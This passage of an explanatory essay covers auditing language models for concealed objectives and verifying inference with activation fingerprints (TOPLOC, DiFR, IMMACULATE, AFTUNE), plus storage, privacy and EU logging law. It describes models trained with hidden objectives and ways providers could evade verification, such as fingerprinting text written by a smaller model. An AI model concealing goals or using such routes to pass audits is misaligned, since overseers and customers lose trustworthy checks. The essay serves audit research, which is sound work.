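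Szablewski and colleagues' results disagree with those of Minder and colleagues on one point, the effect of mixing unrelated data into the training. Adding an equal amount clearly lowered the oracles' accuracy in only two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The disagreement may be partly because mixing also weakened the false beliefs in Minder and colleagues' experiments, especially in Llama, whereas Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to keep the quirk equally strong.

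All of these models had about a billion parameters, and a preference for Italian food is very different from a concealed objective. Larger models might be easier or harder to read. Still, two models that behave almost identically can differ greatly in how much their activations reveal, so success on one test model is weak evidence that a method will work on another. This also applies to the reward-model game, since nearly all of its results come from one version of Haiku 3.5.

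### Models that nobody built for a test

Real models differ from these test models in ways that mostly make auditing harder. Their training covers many subjects, and any unwanted objective would probably have developed alongside useful skills. There may also be no suitable earlier version to compare them with. Szablewski and colleagues got their best results from such comparisons and often got poor results without them. A developer can save copies of a model between training stages, but an outside auditor would have to ask for those copies.

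Evidence from behaviours that nobody planted is still limited. Anthropic describes CHIVE, an automated system that looks for unexpected behaviours in models and explains them by editing the prompts. In one test, agents with tools for reading activations were no better at predicting how the edits would change a model's behaviour than agents that only read the transcript. This shows that access to activations doesn't automatically improve an explanation, although finding a concealed objective is a different task, where the transcript should be less helpful.

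The best example for the opposing view is an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered in Russian, because nobody had planted that behaviour. But without the training data, an outside auditor couldn't have confirmed the cause that the NLA descriptions suggested.

An audit that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. Marks told VentureBeat that it would provide some assurance if skilled investigators looked for hidden goals and found none. The amount of assurance depends on how likely they were to find a hidden goal if one existed. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden objective, and each run has a 12% chance of finding one that exists. One unsuccessful run lowers the suspicion only to 8.9%, while twenty independent ones would lower it to 0.9%. If the objective were harder to detect and each run had only a 2% chance, twenty failures would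 leave the suspicion at 6.9%. Runs that use the same NLA on the same layer aren't independent, since they could all miss the objective for the same reason.

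## Activation fingerprints as audit records

The auditors in these tests could run the model as often as they liked. An auditor who arrives months after an incident has to rely on whatever the developer recorded at the time. Stored activations could prove which computation the developer ran, for example that the advertised model, not a cheaper substitute, answered a customer. They could also let the auditor work out what the model represented when it answered. The first use takes a few bytes per token, and the second can take thousands of times as many.

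### Recording the largest numbers

Many companies sell access to open models that they run on their own hardware. A customer can't see whether such a provider has rounded the weights to save money or added hidden instructions to the prompt. Anyone else with the weights can run the same text through the model again and compare the results.

But a replay rarely gives exactly the same numbers. Computers round after every addition, so adding numbers in a different order changes the result slightly, and the order depends on the hardware and on how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model was given the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different responses, even though it always chose the most likely token. A verifier therefore has to accept small differences and reject large ones.

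*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses a fingerprint, a short summary of the activations, as an audit record. The provider takes the 128 numbers furthest from zero in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. These are the easiest to reproduce because rounding tends to disturb large numbers less than small ones.

Storing each number with its position would take 6 bytes. TOPLOC uses 2 bytes per number because it stores a polynomial that passes through all the points. For example, if position 1 holds the value 5 and position 3 holds 9, the line P(x) = 3 + 2x passes through both, and anyone who knows the positions can recover both values from its two coefficients. In the same way, 128 points determine a polynomial with 128 coefficients. The whole fingerprint takes 258 bytes, or about 8 per token.

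The verifier runs the prompt and response through the model, finds the positions of the 128 largest activations, and calculates the polynomial's value at each. The polynomial gives unrelated values at any positions that were not among the provider's 128 largest. The replay is faster than the original run because the verifier already has the whole response and can process all its tokens at once.

A computer stores each number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The verifier rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much. In honest runs with various hardware and software, at most 28 exponents differed. When Ong and colleagues added a hidden instruction to the prompt, such as to always praise tacos, at least 67 differed, and when they used a different model, at least 125 did. The thresholds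 classified every case correctly.

Smaller changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and they expect the same difficulty with slight retraining or minor changes to a prompt. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's fixed thresholds don't reliably detect quantization.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC to check work from untrusted computers. The computers generated responses for training a language model by reinforcement learning, and submitted fingerprints with them. Validators could check the responses up to 100 times as fast as the computers had generated them, and the result determined whether a computer was rewarded or penalised. Validators could check just a random sample, because no computer knew in advance which responses they would choose.

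### Random projections

Activation-DiFR, the method of Karvonen and colleagues, replaces the largest numbers with random mixtures of all of them. The provider and the verifier use a shared random seed to generate the same matrix P. It has k rows, each as long as the activation a, and the rows are perpendicular to one another. The provider computes the fingerprint

f = Pa

and sends it with the response. The verifier replays the text, gets its own activation â, and measures the distance between the two fingerprints:

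d = |Pa − Pâ|

This works because a random projection roughly preserves relative distances. If the rows of P have length 1 and an activation has D numbers, the projection multiplies the squared distance between two activations by k/D on average. With k = 8 and D = 4,096, two activations that are 10 apart have fingerprints about 0.44 apart. A single distance can be well above or below this estimate, so the verifier averages over several tokens.

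To set the threshold, the verifier collects distances from honest runs on every combination of hardware and software it will accept, then chooses a value that few honest runs exceed. Karvonen and colleagues calibrated their detectors on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

The table shows their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B with false alarms capped at 1% of honest batches. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

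| Tokens checked | Weights quantized to 4 bits | Key-value cache quantized to 8 bits | Wrong random seed for choosing tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.666 | 0.512 | 0.508 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.571 | 0.507 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.507 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.506 |

Karvonen and colleagues' main claim is that their method detects 4-bit quantization from two tokens with a score above 0.999. That score is calculated without a limit on false alarms, and it probably overstates the method's performance. By the same measure, runs with the wrong random seed scored 0.86, although nothing was wrong with their activations. The detector was probably picking up hardware differences between the honest and altered runs. The score calculated with a limit on false alarms, 0.985, is more trustworthy, and it still means that a verifier needs very little text to detect heavy quantization.

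Fingerprints typically take 5 to 20 bytes per token, and less if the provider skips most tokens. For a given accuracy, Activation-DiFR needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC. It needed about 0.3 bytes per token to detect an 8-bit key-value cache in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.6 for TOPLOC. When the provider and verifier ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on different types of GPU, the figures rose to 7.25 and 32 bytes.

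### What a match shows

A match shows that the activations are consistent with the text, but it doesn't show that the model generated the text. Suppose a provider writes "The capital of France is Lyon" by hand, runs the sentence through the correct model, and sends the resulting fingerprints. The verifier runs the same sentence, gets the same activations, and accepts the record, even though the model would have generated "Paris". The wrong random seed went undetected for the same reason. It changed which tokens the model generated, but the activations still matched the resulting text.

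A provider could write responses with a small model, process each finished response once with the large model to produce valid fingerprints, and still save money. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the provider gains little because it has to run the correct model anyway, but they also estimate that processing a finished text is three to five times as efficient as generating it token by token. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this form of cheating.

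A second method from Karvonen and colleagues, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of tokens directly. A model normally picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, but the randomness comes from a seed. If the provider reveals the seed, the verifier can generate the same random numbers g and find the token t with the highest value of

ℓ(t) + T · g(t)

Here ℓ(t) is the model's score for token t, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. In honest runs, the verifier's token matched the provider's more than 98% of the time. Token-DiFR requires no stored activations, but it needed about 300 tokens to detect 4-bit quantization. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods for high-stakes uses.

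Fingerprints are useful evidence only if the developer gave them to somebody else before it had a reason to change the transcript. Otherwise, the developer could edit the transcript after an incident, run the edited version through the model and present the matching fingerprints.

### Checking a model whose weights are secret

All of these methods require the verifier to have the model's weights, so customers can't use them to check a closed model. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to audit such a model. The provider first publishes a hash of the full-precision model, a short code that would change if anything in the model changed. While generating a response, the provider logs the scores behind every choice the model makes, including which token to produce and, in models divided into many "expert" subnetworks, which experts process each token. The provider sends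 the user a hash of this log with the response.

An auditor poses as an ordinary user and reveals itself only after receiving the response and the hash. The provider must then rerun the request with the full-precision model inside secure hardware, forcing the same choices at every step. The secure hardware reports the difference between the logged and recomputed scores, and the auditor never sees the weights.

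Guo and colleagues measured this as a distance between 0 and 1. For Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps in honest runs, 1.7% with 8-bit arithmetic, and 11% when an 8-billion-parameter model was secretly substituted. One request is rarely enough to detect quantization, since the auditor's rule flagged only 1.3% to 10.3% of the quantized responses. But if a provider cheats on a tenth of requests and the auditor detects 1% of those cases, sending 3,000 requests gives the auditor about a 95% chance of detecting the cheating (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰).

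The log takes about 1 KB per token. Storing scores for a full vocabulary of 128,000 would take 256 KB at 2 bytes each, so the 1 KB figure presumably refers to a shorter version that records only which tokens and experts scored highest. The provider can delete the log if nobody asks for an audit within a set time. The rerun in secure hardware takes 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary processing, which is practical only because few requests need it.

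TOPLOC, both DiFR methods and IMMACULATE need the input because their replay starts from the prompt. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a partial exception called AFTUNE. The provider divides the model into blocks of layers and stores the full activations at the boundaries between them, along with their hashes. Secure hardware needs the input text only to check the first block. For each later block, it loads the activations that entered the block, recomputes the layers, and compares the result with the activations that left it.

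The client chooses which blocks to check after the provider has sent the hashes. If the provider has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the client checks ten at random, the client has about a 65% chance of catching it. AFTUNE works for fine-tuning as well as for ordinary use, but its records are large. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the records for 2,048 training examples took up 179 to 304 GB.

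Jin and colleagues also found that rounding errors in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, were too large for reliable checks of ordinary use, because an attacker could hide tampering within the tolerance allowed for those errors. Using 32-bit numbers reduced the errors by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. But many providers run their models in bfloat16 to save memory and time, so a check that requires 32-bit numbers would make their service more expensive.

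### Keeping activations to read later

A fingerprint of eight numbers leaves out nearly everything that an auditor would need to work out what the model represented. For that, the auditor needs the activations themselves or a way to recompute them. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes:

4,096 × 2 × 32 = 262,144 bytes

This is about 262 KB. A conversation of 1,000 tokens would take 262 MB, and a million such conversations would take 262 TB, compared with 5 to 20 GB for their fingerprints. (Ong and colleagues also mention 262 KB, but theirs is the size of one layer's states over 32 tokens.)

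The developer could save space by storing less, but this would limit what a later auditor could learn. The table uses the same model.

| What the developer keeps | Bytes per token | What a later auditor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer at every token | 262,144 | Use any decoder, including one that nobody has invented yet |
| One layer at every token | 8,192 | Use any decoder made for that layer |
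| One layer at one token in 100 | about 82 | Use the same decoders, but only at those tokens |
| Scores from 50 probes | 100 | Get answers to the 50 questions that somebody chose in advance |
| A fingerprint | 5–20 | Check whether a given text and model fit the record |
| The text and a copy of the weights | about 4, plus 16 GB for the weights | Recompute every activation, apart from small rounding differences |

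The option in the last row is the most useful for its size. A developer that keeps the text, the exact weights and an early fingerprint can regenerate all the activations years later and show that they match the original run. Storing full activations makes sense mainly when the developer can't keep the text or the auditor won't have access to the weights.

Recording a single layer is risky because most decoders work on only one. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) uses a natural language autoencoder to audit AI agents. It records the hidden state at the last token before each decision, at layer 20 because the available verbalizer was made for that layer. This record is small, but it would be of little use if a better verbalizer for another layer came out later. If the record instead holds one layer's states at every token, an auditor who has the model's weights can compute all the later layers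 from it.

Probe scores are the least flexible option. If a "truth" probe turns out to have tracked somebody's opinion, as the CCS probes did in the experiments with Alice, the auditor can't apply a better one later. Scores reveal less about the text, but this advantage shrinks as the number of probes grows. Each score is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, so 4,096 independent scores would let anyone who knew the probes calculate the whole activation.

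An archive also needs accurate labels. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) recommends hashing the token numbers, layer, position and numerical precision along with each stored activation, then recomputing a random sample to confirm that it matches. A new version of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can change the activations even when the text looks identical. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* labels each activation as coming from either the exact prompt or a later reconstruction. A small mistake in the reconstruction could create a signal that wasn't there in the original run.

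INTELLECT-2 is a documented case of a developer collecting fingerprints, but these aren't a log that anyone could read later. Anthropic's production monitors read activations, but a monitor can discard each activation after reading it, so their use doesn't show that the company keeps a log.

### Testing guesses against a fingerprint

The records most useful to an auditor also pose the greatest privacy risk to users. Anyone with the model's weights and the hidden states at every token in one layer can use the SIPIT algorithm to recover the text exactly. A fingerprint seems much safer because it contains so few numbers, though someone with the weights could probably use it to test guesses about the text. That risk is inferred from how fingerprints work, not from a tested attack.

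If the provider stores an Activation-DiFR fingerprint for every token, an attacker who knows P could search token by token, as SIPIT does, but compare fingerprints instead of hidden states. This would work better with larger fingerprints. Assume that every wrong token gives a hidden state equally far from the right one, and that rounding noise is a tenth of that distance. With two numbers per fingerprint, about 1% of wrong tokens would have fingerprints within the noise of the right one, or roughly 1,300 of the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. A language model could then pick out the ones that fit the sentence. With eight numbers, a wrong token would have about a one in ten million chance of matching, so usually only the right token would remain.

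Real tokens aren't equally far apart, so the attacker would probably confuse some words with similar meanings. Providers can make the search much harder by storing fingerprints less often. If they store one for every 32 tokens, the attacker has to guess all 32 at once, from about 10¹⁶³ possibilities. But the attacker could still check a specific suspicion, such as whether a user had pasted in a particular leaked document.

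The tests of altered prompts in *TOPLOC* are the closest evidence. Adding even a short instruction changed at least 67 of the 128 exponents, so a wrong guess about the prompt would often be obvious. But Ong and colleagues expect minor changes to be hard to detect, so a guess that was wrong by only a word or two might pass.

Keeping P secret would protect the fingerprints only until an attacker learned the texts behind about 4,096 of them. Because f = Pa is linear, the attacker could then compute the activations for those texts and solve for P. A hash that includes a secret random string offers better protection, since nobody can test a guess without the string. It can't replace the fingerprint, though, because even a tiny rounding difference in a replay would produce a completely different hash. A developer could publish only the hash at first and reveal the fingerprint to an auditor later.

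### What the law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. The article doesn't mention activations, but it sets minimum contents for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, including the times of use and the input data that led to a match.

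These rules don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by safety laws, such as medical devices, Article 12 will apply from 2 August 2028.

A guide to record-keeping from the Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), reproduces Article 19 as it stood before the amendment. The article requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on organisations that use the systems. The guide describes a record as information about inputs, predictions, errors and similar events.

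A developer could therefore probably comply without storing any activations. If its automatic logs included activations, the six-month minimum might apply to them too, but the wording is unclear. Most ordinary chatbot conversations would fall outside these rules, which cover only high-risk systems.

Data protection law may limit what a developer can store. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union known as EDPS v SRB, did not involve AI but is relevant. An EU agency had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a failed bank. It sent some of them to the consulting firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without the details needed to identify who wrote them. The Court held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone, because a recipient may have no way to identify anyone. But the agency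 also had a duty to inform the commenters about who would receive their data, and that duty depended on what the agency itself knew when it collected the data.

The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions. The law firm Baker Botts points out in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* that this regulation defines personal data the same way as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers companies.

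If courts applied this reasoning to activations, whether a file counted as personal data could depend on who held it. A developer that has the weights and knows which account each conversation came from could recover the text and link it to a person, so the file would probably be personal data for the developer. For an outside auditor with neither the weights nor the account details, it might not be. The developer would probably still have to tell its users about the auditor. If the developer later released the weights, the file could become personal data for the auditor too, because the auditor could then recover the text and perhaps identify people from what they had written.

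The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 addresses the related question of whether a trained AI model is anonymous. It calls for assessing, case by case, how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the model. The opinion covers models, not records of individual conversations, but a complete set of hidden states would probably fail a similar test. A sparse fingerprint would be more likely to pass, though that would depend on how well attackers could test guesses against it.
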